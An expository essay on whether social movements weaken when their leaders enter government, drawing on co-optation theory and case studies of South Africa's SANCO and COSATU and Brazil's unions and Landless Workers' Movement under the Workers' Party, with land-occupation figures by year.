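# Movement leaders entering government and the demobilization of their bases

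## How movements enter government and how a weakened base is recognized

Social movements sometimes win a share of state power, and their organizations sometimes shrink, split or become less active afterwards. When Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party became president of Brazil in 2003, organizations of landless people, farm workers and small farmers chose the heads of the government bodies that handled land reform and family farming. *Institutionalization of rural social movements in the Lula government* (Nogueira, 2018) found that the state nonetheless created fewer new settlements for landless families, and that the movements' closeness to the government contributed to their demobilization.

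Arguments about such cases often go wrong because people define "movement" differently. Howard Community College's textbook chapter *Social Movements* defines a social movement as an organized effort by large numbers of people to bring about or impede social change, usually from outside the political system. Nogueira prefers the sociologist Mario Diani's looser definition of a movement as an informal network of people and groups who share an identity and a conflict. On that view, nobody can take a whole movement into government. Particular leaders and organizations enter, and the rest of the network may or may not follow.

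A movement's base is the members, volunteers and local groups whose activity gives it strength, as distinct from its leaders and staff. Demobilization is a lasting fall in the base's protests, meetings, membership, dues or volunteering, so a union that rests for a year after a long strike has not demobilized.

Institutionalization is a movement's shift to regular, recognized dealings with the state, such as a seat on a policy council. It need not harm the base. Lima (2020), in *The Institutionalisation of Social Movements*, interviewed 29 current and former members of a municipal housing council in Maracanaú, in Brazil's northeast, and found that taking part taught housing activists negotiation and debating skills. In some cases, these skills might help them keep their autonomy, the ability to choose their leaders, funding and tactics without the government's consent.

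Co-optation is a narrower concept. An institution co-opts its challengers when it brings them inside in a way that reduces their opposition without giving them matching power. Holdo and Bengtsson, in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, add that challengers who no longer look independent lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. This also gives officials a reason to avoid co-opting them. Holdo, in *Power Games*, argues that even elites who care only about keeping power may often do better by cooperating conditionally, because cooperation confers a legitimacy that co-optation does not. So the fact that activists hold government posts does not by itself show that they have been co-opted.

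### Selznick and Michels

The scholarly use of "co-optation" goes back to the American sociologist Philip Selznick and his 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the American South. Selznick defined co-optation, in Lima's paraphrase, as absorbing new elements into an organization's leadership structure as a means of survival. His case was less one-sided than the word now suggests, because the agency brought in the region's established farm interests and they steered its agricultural programme towards their own ends. Selznick therefore distinguished formal co-optation, in which an organization shares the appearance and routine work of authority, from informal co-optation, in which it shares real power with people strong enough to demand it. Complaints about co-opted activists nearly always concern the formal kind.

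A generation earlier, Robert Michels argued in *Oligarchy*, an extract from his 1911 book on political parties, that leaders drift away from members in any large organization. Ten thousand people cannot deliberate in one hall, so they appoint delegates. The delegates acquire expert knowledge, and members with ordinary jobs cannot replace them at short notice, so the delegates become indispensable and eventually independent. Michels summarized this as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He thought parliamentary work widened the gap further.

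Michels drew heavily on the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged from 1902 to 1907 and which had never held national office when he wrote. If he was right, a base can turn passive without any of its leaders entering government. But his evidence consists of anecdotes from European socialist parties and unions, with no systematic comparison between parties that became oligarchies and parties that did not. He also relied on supposed national character, attributing German deference partly to the influence of the Prussian drill sergeant. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) makes a weaker claim, that large parties show "at least a tendency" to come under the control of their professional staff, and Michels's evidence supports little more than that.

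Later writers described co-optation as a sequence that researchers can look for, and Nogueira sets out two such models. Murphree, Wright and Ebaugh based theirs on a company's failed attempt to win over local opponents of a toxic waste plan in Texas. It has three components: channelling the opposition into a manageable setting, bringing in its representatives, and controlling how prominent the disputed issue remains. In Coy and Hedeen's model, based on community mediation in the United States, the institution engages the movement, takes over its language and techniques, assimilates its leaders while changing the programme's goals, and finally regulates what is left. Nogueira doubts that either model fits Brazil. He argues that the activists inside Lula's government identified with its project and chose restraint, and that nobody had to buy or manipulate them. His evidence comes largely from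 interviews with those officials, who had some reason to describe their restraint as a choice. Still, he raises a real possibility that a base can demobilize without co-optation.

### Four ways in

Movements reach government by several routes, and the routes put different strains on the base.

An allied party can win power while the movement remains a separate organization, as happened with South Africa's civic associations in 1994 and Brazil's rural movements under Lula. Nogueira reports that the main leaders of the Brazilian movements stayed outside the government and had direct access to the president and ministers, while other activists with technical knowledge took government posts. If a movement demobilizes even though its top leaders stayed outside, the loss of those leaders to government cannot be the explanation.

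Other movements form their own party, which then joins a coalition, as the German Greens did at national level in 1998. Such a party is usually a junior partner, meaning it does not hold the head of government's post. Its ministers have to defend compromises with a larger party, and members who once marched against a policy may see their own deputies vote for it.

An office-holder can also appoint individual advocates. An appointee owes her post to the office-holder, who can usually also remove her. The organization she leaves keeps its members and independence but loses an experienced person, and it may gain an ally in government. In 1977, President Jimmy Carter appointed consumer and environmental advocates to his administration. More recently, people from AI safety organizations have taken posts in AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their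 risks.

Finally, a party can absorb a campaign network, even if none of its volunteers enter government. After the 2008 American election, Barack Obama's volunteer organization became part of the Democratic National Committee. A party that does this gains control of the network's staff, budget and contact lists, so it can decide what the volunteers hear and what work they are asked to do.

Actual cases mix these routes. In Brazil, an allied party's victory came with many appointments. An observer who describes this only as "the leaders went into government" will miss that the base may have kept its leaders but lost its opponent.

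### Measuring a base

Michels described participation in a party as layered. Voters are at the bottom. Above them are enrolled members, perhaps a tenth of the voters or as few as a thirtieth, then the much smaller number who regularly attend meetings, then officials, then a handful of executives. The usual measures of a movement's strength each cover one layer, and one layer can grow while another shrinks.

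Vote counts are the easiest evidence to obtain about a movement's base, but also the least direct. A party in office can gain voters through publicity and its policies while its local groups lose members. Michels gives an early example of this gap between voters and the base. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament resigned their seats after disagreeing with the party's rank and file about a general strike, which the deputies had repudiated. Voters re-elected all but three of those who resigned. Someone who looked only at that result would have missed the dispute within the party.

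Protest counts measure the base's activity more directly, but they depend on who records the protests. Researchers usually take them from newspapers, police files or activists' own logs, and reporters favour events that are large, violent or near their offices. If editors lose interest in a cause, its protests will seem to decline. A simple count also gives a picket of thirty people the same weight as a march of thirty thousand. And a group that gains a council seat may take its grievance there and march less, even though its members are as active as before.

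Protest counts also don't show who started a protest. Michels recalls that the public took the Ruhr miners' strike of 1905 for a spontaneous revolt against cautious union leaders, though those leaders had spent months rousing the miners with talk of a strike. A base that relies on its leaders to rouse it can look strong while they keep calling on it but do very little once they stop.

Organizations report their own membership figures and have reasons to inflate them. The number of members may decide how many delegates a branch sends to the organization's congress, or how seriously a minister takes a union in negotiations, so lapsed members stay on the list. People also join a governing party for the jobs it can give them, so its membership can grow while older activists drift away.

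Dues are harder to fake because members have to pay them, but they are a poor measure of activity. Michels observed that parties could compel members to pay but not to vote or take part. Dues can also come from nonmembers. Until 2017, Brazilian law required every formally employed worker to contribute a day's wages a year to the union system, whether or not they had joined a union. Under such a rule, steady dues don't show that anyone still comes to meetings.

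Leadership turnover is the hardest sign to interpret. Many departures may mean that a movement has lost its organizers to government, or that a younger generation has displaced the older leaders. Low turnover may reflect loyalty or a closed clique. Even rotation that looks healthy can be arranged among insiders. According to Michels, leaders in parts of the German party took turns nominating one another as congress delegates, and the members seldom noticed.

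The sensible course is to use measures from at least two layers and give most weight to those that require participants' time, such as attendance and volunteering. Unfortunately, organizations record these least. Interviews can fill part of the gap if used with care. Lima warns that activists who sit on government bodies may try to appear more autonomous than they are, which is one reason she looked at how far the council members criticized the government.

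### What would have happened anyway

Even when several good measures show that a movement's base shrank after its leaders took office, their departure may not have caused the decline. People who marched for a law tend to go home once they have it, and many supporters regard the election of an ally as a victory in itself. Economic growth can weaken a base too, most obviously in movements of the unemployed. Argentina's economy was growing fast when its unemployed workers' movements became quieter. Waves of protest also end without leaders taking government posts, as participants tire or quarrel over tactics, or as the police wear them down.

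The timing of invitations also makes simple before-and-after comparisons look weak. Politicians offer posts to movements strong enough to be useful or dangerous, which generally means movements near their peak, and these are more likely to shrink than grow. EBSCO's *Four Stages of Social Movements* describes the conventional life cycle as emergence, coalescence, bureaucratization and decline. A movement that has the trained staff and recognized spokespeople a minister can negotiate with has already reached the third stage. The scheme is only a rough description, but if it holds, a movement whose leaders enter government may have been about to decline anyway.

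Protest does not necessarily end when a movement gains access to government. Goldstone (2004), in *More social movements or fewer?*, disputes the textbook view that movements protest because they lack access to the political system, which would make a quiet base after entry unsurprising. He argues that politically active groups more often use protest together with other methods, and that the spread of democracy should therefore increase movement activity. His argument concerns whole societies and cannot predict the course of a single organization. Still, if he is right, a movement that stops protesting as soon as it has allies in office has given up a method it could have kept using, and its silence needs explaining. There are many possible explanations, from the loss of organizers to reluctance to embarrass an ally, but it is hard to show that any of them caused the silence.

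Timing is the simplest check on whether entering government weakened a movement's base. If it did, the decline should begin after entry and be steeper in the branches that lost more organizers to government. Timing alone rules out some popular accounts. Poland's Solidarity, the trade union whose leaders took office in 1989, had already lost most of its members under martial law in the early 1980s, so entering government cannot explain that loss.

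Comparing a movement that entered government with similar groups that stayed out gives better evidence, because they all lived through the same economy and the same wave of protest. Suppose one farmers' union joins the government and its protests fall from 100 a year to 40, while a similar union stays out and its protests fall from 100 to 70. The second union's decline of 30 is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so entry may explain the other 30 of the first union's decline of 60. The estimate depends on how alike the unions are, and governments do not choose partners at random. Lima cites research on Brazil which found that organizations that were already strong in their own right before they joined official bodies were better at keeping their autonomy afterwards, so any comparison has to match groups on their earlier strength. If discontented members leave the union in government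 for the one outside, they also help keep up the outside union's protests, and the gap between the two overstates the total loss of activity. Federal countries provide some of the closest matches. The German Greens, for example, have governed in some states while in opposition in others during the same years.

The last test comes when the ally loses office. If protest returns within a few months, the members and local groups had survived but were holding back, most likely because of the alliance. However, a hostile new government provokes protest by itself, so this inference holds only if protest recovers more than it does among groups that never had an ally in power. If protest does not return, the ally's years in office may have emptied the local groups, or the protest wave may have ended before the ally was elected. Only branch records showing when the groups stopped meeting and where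 their organizers had gone by then can distinguish these explanations.

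## South Africa's civic associations after 1994

Civic associations, or civics, were residents' organizations in the townships where apartheid forced most urban black South Africans to live. In the 1980s, when the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, was illegal, the civics gave its supporters a way to organize. They campaigned over rents, services and housing, and were best known for boycotts in which households stopped paying rent and service charges. In 1985 and 1986, residents of some Eastern Cape townships briefly took a share of local power. In *Kwazakele*, a study of one Eastern Cape township, Cherry (2000) calls this a moment of popular power. In *South Africa's Civic Association Movement*, Lanegran (1995) argued that the ANC owed its later victory largely to the civics' members, who had mobilized township residents.

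The government lifted its ban on the ANC in 1990. Many senior civic leaders then moved into ANC posts, and some activists asked whether the civics still had a purpose. The ANC's political education department thought they did, and wrote in 1991 that their independence "must be jealously protected". In March 1992 civic leaders formed the South African National Civic Organisation (SANCO), which turned independent local and regional bodies into branches of one national organization. Zuern (2004) explains in *Is Sanco a sleeping giant?* that they chose this structure so that the civics could speak nationally with one voice, though she thinks it suits a political party better than a grassroots association. The structure also made each level answer to the one above. SANCO had real influence at first, and in 1993 it helped negotiate the law that governed the change to elected, non-racial local councils.

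### Leaders and money

SANCO's national executive had fifteen posts, six for office-bearers and nine for the heads of departments such as housing and education. Seekings (1997), in *SANCO*, traced what became of the first people to hold them. The president and one colleague won seats in parliament in April 1994, and the vice-president followed in 1995. Four more members entered provincial legislatures, and two took senior jobs in the provincial civil service. In all, SANCO lost nine of its fifteen national leaders to government. To fill the presidency in 1995, it had to bring in Mlungisi Hlongwane, who was not on the national executive at the time, and nobody on the executive that took office in 1997 had sat on the original one. SANCO also lost provincial leaders. In the Western Cape, the provincial secretary went to the legislature in 1994, and the vice-chairperson and three of the most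 active executive members went into local government in 1996.

Government jobs account for nine of the departures, so other members must have left for other reasons. SANCO's general secretary complained to its 1997 conference about people who accepted a post and then seemed to disappear. At the local level, the loss was smaller on paper than it might appear. SANCO's policy required anyone who entered government to resign from its leadership, but Zuern reports that when more than half of its leaders entered government through the local elections, many kept their SANCO positions.

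SANCO's money ran out a little later. Foreign donors such as the European Union, the Swedish labour movement and the American aid agency had funded it as part of the struggle against apartheid, and that reason for giving ended when an elected government took office. Poor bookkeeping made matters worse, since SANCO could not produce audited accounts for any year. Its national income still stayed fairly steady until 1996. Then, according to unaudited accounts, grants and donations fell from R1.6 million to R0.4 million in a single financial year, while spending stayed near R2 million. Telephone lines were cut off over unpaid bills, and thieves took uninsured cars and computers.

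Membership dues should have filled the gap. Members were supposed to pay R6 a year, split equally among four levels of the organization, so a million of them would have sent R1.5 million to the national office and covered most of its costs. SANCO never came close to raising that much. Branches and provinces kept what they collected, and a membership drive begun in 1995 had little success. SANCO relaunched it in December 1996 with a target of two million members within a year. Four months later it had about 5,000, and Hlongwane guessed that half the delegates at the 1997 conference had joined within the past week.

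The civics' base is hard to measure because SANCO had no reliable membership count from its strong years to compare with the weak ones. Steinberg (1994), in *A Place for Civics in a Liberal Democratic Polity?*, pointed out that the civics claimed to represent their communities although they had not been elected through any testable procedure. Hlongwane later claimed 6.3 million members. In *The changing faces of urban civic organisation*, Seekings (2011) calls this figure absurd and doubts that membership ever reached half a million.

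### Two hats

In February 1997, SANCO's leaders dropped the rule that made office-holders in government resign from SANCO's leadership, which allowed dual office-holding, or "wearing two hats". Hlongwane explained that "the cream of our leadership" had gone into government and left the organization short of people. Seekings thought the change also had an unstated motive, since councillors who were also SANCO officials could fight for influence inside the ANC, which had been taking over the civics' role in local politics.

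Opposition to SANCO leaders also holding government office centred on Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg. One activist there asked whether a mayor who chaired the local SANCO branch would lead a SANCO march against the council and then accept its memorandum on the council's behalf. Mzwanele Mayekiso, a civic leader from the Johannesburg township of Alexandra and brother of SANCO's first president, argued that an organization should let its leaders hold both positions only if it planned to run its own candidates. His side lost at the 1997 conference, which elected a national leadership that included none of the Gauteng critics. SANCO suspended Mayekiso that July during a separate dispute over its research institute. In 1998 he and Ali Tleane launched a rival body, the National Association of Residents and Civic Organisations, which did not last long. Other groups broke away in the Eastern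 and Northern Cape.

Turnover among SANCO's leaders ended, as supporters of the new rule had wanted. Hlongwane stayed on as president until 2008, and Seekings attributes the end of the turnover to dual office-holding. Some of it would probably have ended anyway, because South Africa had filled a new parliament, new provincial legislatures and new local councils between 1994 and 1996, and the demand for experienced leaders could not recur on that scale. SANCO also held its fourth national conference almost six years after its third, though its constitution required one every four years, and leaders who rarely face an election tend to keep their posts.

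The leadership of the South African National Civic Organisation (SANCO) increasingly overlapped with the government's. In the early 2000s SANCO's deputy president was an ANC member of parliament who chaired the committee on local government, the subject on which SANCO most needed to criticize the government. Its Gauteng president was speaker of the provincial legislature.

### The 2002 strike and the factional fights

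SANCO kept protesting for several years after the two-hats decision, although critics had feared that the decision would stop it. In a 1999 paper on its future, published in the ANC's discussion journal *Umrabulo* (No. 7, 3rd Quarter 1999), SANCO considered running its own candidates in local elections. It also objected to a 1998 document in which the ANC and its allies had proposed that ANC branches should work "much more as a civic". In May 2000 SANCO joined a protest against Johannesburg's plan to restructure city services. In 2001 it supported a two-day strike against privatization called by the Congress of South African Trade Unions (COSATU), which was also allied with the ANC.

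When COSATU called another strike in 2002, SANCO pulled out at the last minute. Hlongwane, quoted by Zuern, said it did so because the campaign had moved beyond privatization and begun to question the ANC's leadership of the alliance. SANCO then endorsed the government's policy of charging residents enough to cover the cost of their services. That November the minister of public enterprises, whose department was at the centre of the privatization dispute, joined SANCO's national executive, and the deputy minister of minerals and energy became its treasurer. This reversed the usual direction of co-optation, in which a movement's leaders join the government.

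In return, President Thabo Mbeki called for SANCO to become a full member of the ANC's alliance, and in May 2003 SANCO received public credit for an agreement to write off R1.39 billion that Johannesburg residents owed for services. Zuern attributes the write-off largely to pressure from more radical groups, which the government kept out of the talks. Seekings says that an ANC promise to help with SANCO's debts may also have influenced the 2002 decision. If so, SANCO was tied to the party by money as well as by dual office-holding, and it would have needed the party's help less if it had collected its own dues.

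SANCO's tie to the ANC also brought the party's internal quarrels into SANCO. In 2006 Hlongwane endorsed Mbeki for a third term as ANC president, and rival SANCO officials announced that they had suspended him. At the national conference that December, competing delegations demanded recognition, a fist fight reportedly broke out, and the meeting ended without electing anyone. The factions set up parallel structures and went to court. In early 2007 the ANC stepped in, and SANCO lost the power to choose its own leaders. The ANC created an interim leadership of thirteen people, six nominated by SANCO and the rest from the ANC, COSATU and the Communist Party.

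SANCO split again after Mbeki's supporters, who had lost control of the ANC, founded a new party in late 2008. Hlongwane joined it and SANCO expelled him. Activists and some whole branches in the Western and Eastern Cape also left SANCO. Ruth Bhengu, an ANC member of parliament, won SANCO's presidency by 792 votes to 510. Hlongwane had rejoined the ANC by March 2009.

In a letter to the newspaper *Cape Times*, *Understanding SANCO's decline*, Thulani Dasa, a community activist in the Cape Town township of Khayelitsha, described an organization that had lost its credibility to factional contests and self-enrichment. He repeated reports that some leaders obstruct building projects to win contracts for themselves. He named no cases and gave no figures for members or branches, so the letter is one local critic's opinion and does not establish SANCO's condition nationally. The ANC's loss of Cape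 Town and the Western Cape to the Democratic Alliance, an opposition party, might have made protest easier for an independent civic movement, but Dasa thought SANCO was unprepared and sometimes saw the change as a threat to its identity.

### What happened in the branches

The national office could collapse with little effect on most branches, because they had never received much from it. The branches themselves fared unevenly, but better than the national office. Zuern found that activity in most local civics reached a low in the mid-1990s, when civic leaders and sometimes entire civics worked on ANC election campaigns. Attendance then recovered in a number of areas, while many other branches closed. Where it recovered, turnout depended on the issue. Proposed increases in water and electricity prices drew many residents, and the halls overflowed when authorities threatened to cut off the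 power.

*A Civil Movement or a Movement of Civics?* (Heller and Ntlokonkulu, 2001) reports that Soweto's civics were lively in the late 1990s. Seekings cites it alongside similar findings from Port Elizabeth, parts of Cape Town and townships near Johannesburg. In Tshwane, the municipality that includes Pretoria, Zuern found SANCO leaders with a busy schedule of meetings. They encouraged protests, against SANCO's official line, and then presented themselves to the council as reasonable people to negotiate with. Even these leaders had trouble signing up members and reviving defunct branches.

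A civic branch that is inactive for a year and then fills a hall for a meeting has not clearly demobilized. Seekings observed in 1997 that support for civics was often intermittent and tied to the issue at hand. But researchers tend to study places with visible activity, and nobody counted the branches that closed, so their studies can show that demobilization was incomplete without showing how far it went.

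Where branches survived, councillors could still use patronage to keep them quiet, even when their activists had never held a government post. Seekings describes research in the Cape Town township of Guguletu in 2005 and 2006, which found that ANC councillors used food parcels, public works jobs and even public housing to keep potential critics in check. SANCO's local leaders depended on good relations with these councillors.

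### Competing explanations

Mzwanele Mayekiso, in *The Civic Movement in South Africa*, written around the end of 1996, blamed the civics' decline partly on the loss of leaders to what he called the gravy train, which included jobs in business and non-governmental organizations as well as government. He also listed causes unrelated to leaders: funding had dried up, activists no longer shared a socialist goal, and better-off residents were moving out of the townships.

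Elected councils are the strongest rival explanation. Before the local elections of 1995 and 1996, a civic was often the only body that could speak for a township with any legitimacy. Afterwards residents had councillors, who could choose whether to consult the civic. The civics would have lost much of their role even if all their leaders had refused office. Cherry's evidence from Kwazakele fits this account. Using five surveys of residents between 1993 and 2000, she found that direct forms of participation declined as politics settled down, while voting and involvement in civil society stayed high. However, Kwazakele is a single township in a region with an unusually strong tradition of protest. *From people's politics to state politics (1994)* dates the turn towards the state to the years before the ANC took office.

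The timing of the civics' decline does not show whether the new councils or the loss of leaders better explains it. The local elections created the councils and moved civic activists onto them in the same months, and the civics reached their low point in the same few years.

The withdrawal of donors explains the collapse of the national office better than it explains why branches became inactive. The head office spent half its income on salaries, and the worst cuts came in 1996, after most of the national leaders had left. But local civics had also received outside money, including almost R14 million that one South African trust gave their advice offices between 1987 and 1992.

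The ANC's own branches were also weak, which makes it harder to treat the civics as a special case. A 1999 discussion paper in the party's journal acknowledged that the ANC was organizationally weaker than in 1994 and cited careerism, patronage and a lack of mass mobilization. This may point to a general retreat from activism after liberation. But the loss of leaders to government could also explain the ANC's decline, because the party had sent a large part of its leadership into the state.

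Seekings also argued that residents' interests had diverged as township households became more unequal and some of the grievances that once united them faded. Later events count against this explanation more than the others. From 2000, new movements organized poor residents around the same issues the civics had once championed. The Anti-Privatisation Forum in Johannesburg helped residents remove prepaid water meters. The Soweto Electricity Crisis Committee illegally reconnected households that the authorities had cut off, and the Western Cape Anti-Eviction Campaign resisted removals in Cape Town.

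The founders of SANCO's competitors had given up on working through the ANC. *State civil society relations in post apartheid SA*, an article in the South African Labour Bulletin, quotes the activist Ashwin Desai, who wrote in 2002 that trying to win the party to a left-wing programme was a dead end. One of their leaders, Trevor Ngwane of the Soweto committee, had been an ANC councillor in 1997, so leaders also moved from office into the movements. In 1997 Seekings had expected SANCO to drift without making a firm choice. By 2011 he thought its choices had helped to create its competitors, and that they would have struggled to gain much support if SANCO had taken a more militant line on privatization and services.

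It is uncertain how much of a base these movements had. Researchers whom Seekings cites put the Soweto committee's active core at perhaps a thousand people, mostly middle-aged or elderly, who cared more about affordable electricity than about their leaders' anti-capitalism. Activists within the movements wrote much of the more enthusiastic work about them. Still, the movements' existence shows that township protest had partly moved out of SANCO, so counting only SANCO's meetings would overstate the decline in protest.

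### The comparison with COSATU

Like SANCO, COSATU's unions lost most of their foreign aid and many of their most experienced leaders, who moved to parliament, municipal councils, the civil service and business. Seekings gives no count of these departures as exact as the one for SANCO's executive. Yet in 1996 the unions had just under two million members, whose dues of R8 to R40 a month supported more than 1,500 full-time officials. Seekings estimated that the unions' combined income and staff were each close to a hundred times SANCO's.

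The unions had advantages over the civics that were unrelated to the loss of leaders. Employers deducted union dues directly from wages, while a civic had to send someone door to door to ask pensioners and the unemployed for R6. Households that paid nothing still benefited from a lower electricity tariff. Most importantly, the new democracy gave residents an elected council that rivaled the civics, but it created no rival to the unions in bargaining with employers. Steady dues are weak evidence of active members, as in the German party that Michels studied, but COSATU gave stronger evidence when it struck against its own ally's privatization policy in 2001 and 2002.

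The loss of leaders to government therefore cannot by itself empty an organization of this kind, although it did weaken the unions. Seekings cites research that found many of them swung between dogmatic and pragmatic positions and reacted to events instead of planning ahead, and COSATU was worried enough in 1996 to set up a commission on the unions' future. But a federation with 1,500 paid officials can promote a replacement when its general secretary goes to parliament. SANCO had a handful of overstretched volunteers and a head office that could not always pay its telephone bill, and it had to look outside its own executive for its third president.

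## Brazil's unions and landless workers under the Workers' Party

Union leaders, Catholic activists and left-wing intellectuals founded Brazil's Workers' Party (Partido dos Trabalhadores, PT) in 1980, under military rule. Its best-known figure was Lula, who led a metalworkers' union near São Paulo. In 1983 many of the same unionists created the Central Única dos Trabalhadores (CUT), which became the country's largest union federation. The Landless Workers' Movement (MST), formed in 1984, organized poor families to occupy large estates, camp there in black plastic tents and demand that the state expropriate the land and divide it among them. The PT held the presidency from January 2003 until 2016 and regained it in 2023 under Lula.

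In *Securing Social Governability*, Gómez Bruera argues that the PT and these allies stayed close as both moved towards the state, whereas many scholars thought the party drifted away from them as it chased votes and took office. He thinks the basis of the relationship changed. The party and the movements had shared a programme in opposition, but in office the party had jobs and money to give out, which helped it keep strikes and protests at a manageable level. He calls this securing social governability, and doesn't think it was always a calculated strategy.

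While governing cities, the PT had learned to fear its own allies. When it ran the city of São Paulo around 1990, bus drivers from a CUT union shut down public transport for nine days. A later PT mayor, Marta Suplicy, gave posts to many leaders of the city's housing movement. The movement had often demonstrated outside the housing department under conservative mayors, but it stopped after these appointments, even though housing was not a priority of her administration. Gómez Bruera cites research that found the city government used the appointments to pressure individual activists.

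His evidence that the party and its allies stayed close comes partly from surveys of PT delegates, almost two-thirds of whom still participated in at least one civil society organization. But the surveys did not define participation, and they covered party delegates, so they cannot show whether ordinary members of the CUT or the MST were as active as before.

### Jobs and money

Lula gave union leaders about a third of the posts in his first cabinet. Below the cabinet, the best figures come from a survey of senior officials by the political scientist Maria Celina d'Araujo. According to Nogueira, it found that 46% of officials in the three highest grades had strong connections with social movements in Lula's first term, and 46.3% in his second. Gómez Bruera says the survey recorded participation in a movement, so the 46% probably includes many people who never led one. He adds that it found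 many union members in these posts, though few Brazilian workers belong to unions.

Nogueira also reports that about 80% of these officials belonged to the PT. This figure is hard to believe, because the PT governed in coalition and Gómez Bruera says that allied parties nominated many of the appointees. The 80% may be the PT's share of officials who belonged to a party.

Nogueira reports that the farm workers' confederation CONTAG named the heads of two departments in the Ministry of Agrarian Development, a federation of family farmers named a third, and the MST named the leadership of INCRA, the land reform agency. The MST disputes this. Its best-known leader, João Pedro Stédile, told Gómez Bruera that the movement had "no participation in the government whatsoever". But Clarice dos Santos, who had made her career in both the MST and the PT, became director of INCRA's education programme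 with the MST's support. She said she knew that talks about posts had taken place, though she had not been part of them. Both accounts could be narrowly accurate, since the MST's top leaders stayed out of office while people they trusted took government posts, but Stédile's claim of "total autonomy" is hard to reconcile with dos Santos's account.

Money mattered at least as much as government posts. The government transferred large sums to cooperatives linked to the MST for training and technical assistance, and greatly expanded cheap credit for small farmers. The MST collected a percentage of the credit its members received. Paul Singer, a senior official in Lula's government, said the movement could not break with the administration because so many of its people depended on that credit. Dos Santos acknowledged that public money "did diminish anti-government reactions", though she thought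 it helped small farmers and kept the organization alive while land reform stalled.

The CUT relied on state money before the PT took office. In the 1990s, under President Fernando Henrique Cardoso, a federal fund for workers paid it to run job agencies and training. João Felício, a former CUT president, defended the PT's appointments by saying that earlier governments had filled posts with businessmen and the PT was entitled to appoint people from its own base. Gómez Bruera argues that the organizations' protests became more moderate, but he found no substantive evidence that they stopped mobilizing because they received state money. CONTAG, for example, kept its annual march, but the march lost most of its anti-government language, and CONTAG's leaders used it to negotiate with ministries for resources.

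### The pension reform of 2003

The clearest case of restraint came in Lula's first year. In his inaugural speech he asked supporters for patience. The government then sent Congress a bill that cut the pension rights of public employees, including the right to retire on their highest salary. The PT and the CUT had opposed such a reform under Cardoso. The minister promoting it, Ricardo Berzoini, was a former leader of a bank workers' union. The government wanted to reduce the deficit, and Gómez Bruera thinks it also wanted to reassure the financial markets.

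The bill hurt the CUT's largest group of members, the public-sector unions. Lula spoke at the federation's national congress that June. He told the delegates they were all one family, explained why the reforms were necessary and promised that he would "not forget his historical commitments". He received a standing ovation, though some radical union leaders booed him. Lula joked that people had also booed him when he wanted to create the PT and the CUT.

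The congress then elected a new CUT president. The incumbent, Felício, came from the schoolteachers' union, and the CUT traditionally re-elected its presidents. But teachers stood to lose from the pension reform, and Felício's supporters say he meant to be more critical of the government. Lula backed Luiz Marinho, a metalworker from Lula's former union, and Marinho won. Marinho's supporters said they wanted a skilled negotiator. Gómez Bruera concludes that the party opposed Felício because of the pension bill. This is an inference, but the timing makes it a reasonable one.

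Under Marinho, the CUT tried to soften the bill without opposing it outright. The public-sector unions demanded that the government withdraw it and voted to strike. The CUT's leaders refused to sign the petition for withdrawal and were reluctant to support the strike. They eventually supported it but organized no strong resistance, and Congress passed the reform without major changes. Marinho became labour minister in 2005 and promoted a law limiting public employees' right to strike. The CUT opposed the law.

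Artur Henrique, a later president of the CUT, recalled that people were confused about "what was the government, what was the party and what was the union". The episode is better evidence of restrained leadership than of a demobilized base, because the members most affected did strike. Some of the restraint also came from the unions themselves. The CUT's private-sector unions lost nothing from the reform, and some of their leaders saw the election of a metalworker as a victory that outweighed any single policy. The PT expelled four members of Congress who opposed the reform, and they founded a rival party. Some left-wing unions also left the CUT over the following years.

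### Land occupations by year

The MST's base is easier to follow over time because researchers count land occupations, its main form of protest. DATALUTA's *Relatório Brasil 2016* (2017), by a network of university research groups, gives annual figures for occupations by all rural movements and for new settlements the state created for landless families. Cardoso was president until the end of 2002, followed by two PT presidents, Lula from 2003 to 2010 and Dilma Rousseff from 2011 to 2016.

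| Year | Occupations | Families taking part | New settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 856 | 113,909 | 669 |
| 2000 | 519 | 81,640 | 424 |
| 2001 | 273 | 44,927 | 483 |
| 2002 | 269 | 40,146 | 386 |
| 2003 | 539 | 89,958 | 326 |
| 2004 | 662 | 111,447 | 460 |
| 2005 | 561 | 71,884 | 876 |
| 2006 | 545 | 57,868 | 718 |
| 2007 | 533 | 69,484 | 389 |
| 2008 | 389 | 38,827 | 329 |
| 2009 | 391 | 37,075 | 298 |
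| 2010 | 184 | 16,936 | 211 |
| 2011 | 226 | 25,369 | 112 |
| 2012 | 253 | 23,145 | 119 |
| 2013 | 256 | 23,301 | 136 |
| 2014 | 235 | 30,888 | 144 |
| 2015 | 251 | 38,789 | 81 |
| 2016 | 212 | 27,454 | 28 |

Other accounts give different figures for 2010. Araujo (2016), in *A Relação entre a Redução das Ocupações de Terra e as Mudanças*, gives both 116 and 166. The 116 is probably a mistake, since he also says the 2010 figure is 690 below the 1999 peak, which matches 166. DATALUTA revises its past figures as it checks them, which may explain why its later report gives 184.

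The decline also partly reflects a change in how the data were collected. One of DATALUTA's sources, the government's agrarian ombudsman, supplied no data for 2008 or for any year from 2010. But the totals for 2008, without the ombudsman, and 2009, with it, are almost identical, so the missing source is unlikely to explain why the count halved in 2010.

The timing of land occupations does not fit a simple account in which government posts demobilized the movement. Occupations doubled in 2003, just as the movements' nominees were taking office. *MST conducted 45% more land occupations under Lula, according to CPT* (2006) reports that the Pastoral Land Commission (CPT), a church body, counted 992 MST occupations in Lula's first term, against 683 in Cardoso's second. The steepest falls came in 2008 and 2010, five years or more after the appointments began. Occupations had also fallen by 69%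 between 1999 and 2002, when the movement had no ally in the presidency, a decline about as large as the one from 2004 to 2016.

### Why the occupations fell

Araujo thinks the government's failure to provide land was one of the main causes. Under Cardoso, new settlements had encouraged more occupations, because families saw that camping on an estate could win them a farm. Cardoso then cut the money for settlements and in 2001 barred officials from inspecting occupied land for two years, which blocked its expropriation. Lula and Rousseff kept the rule. Lula's government also relied heavily on giving legal title to people who already lived on land in the Amazon, which did nothing for families in camps elsewhere. They waited longer, and many gave up. João Paulo Rodrigues, an MST leader, said this delay made recruiting hard and denied that the government's social programmes were to blame.

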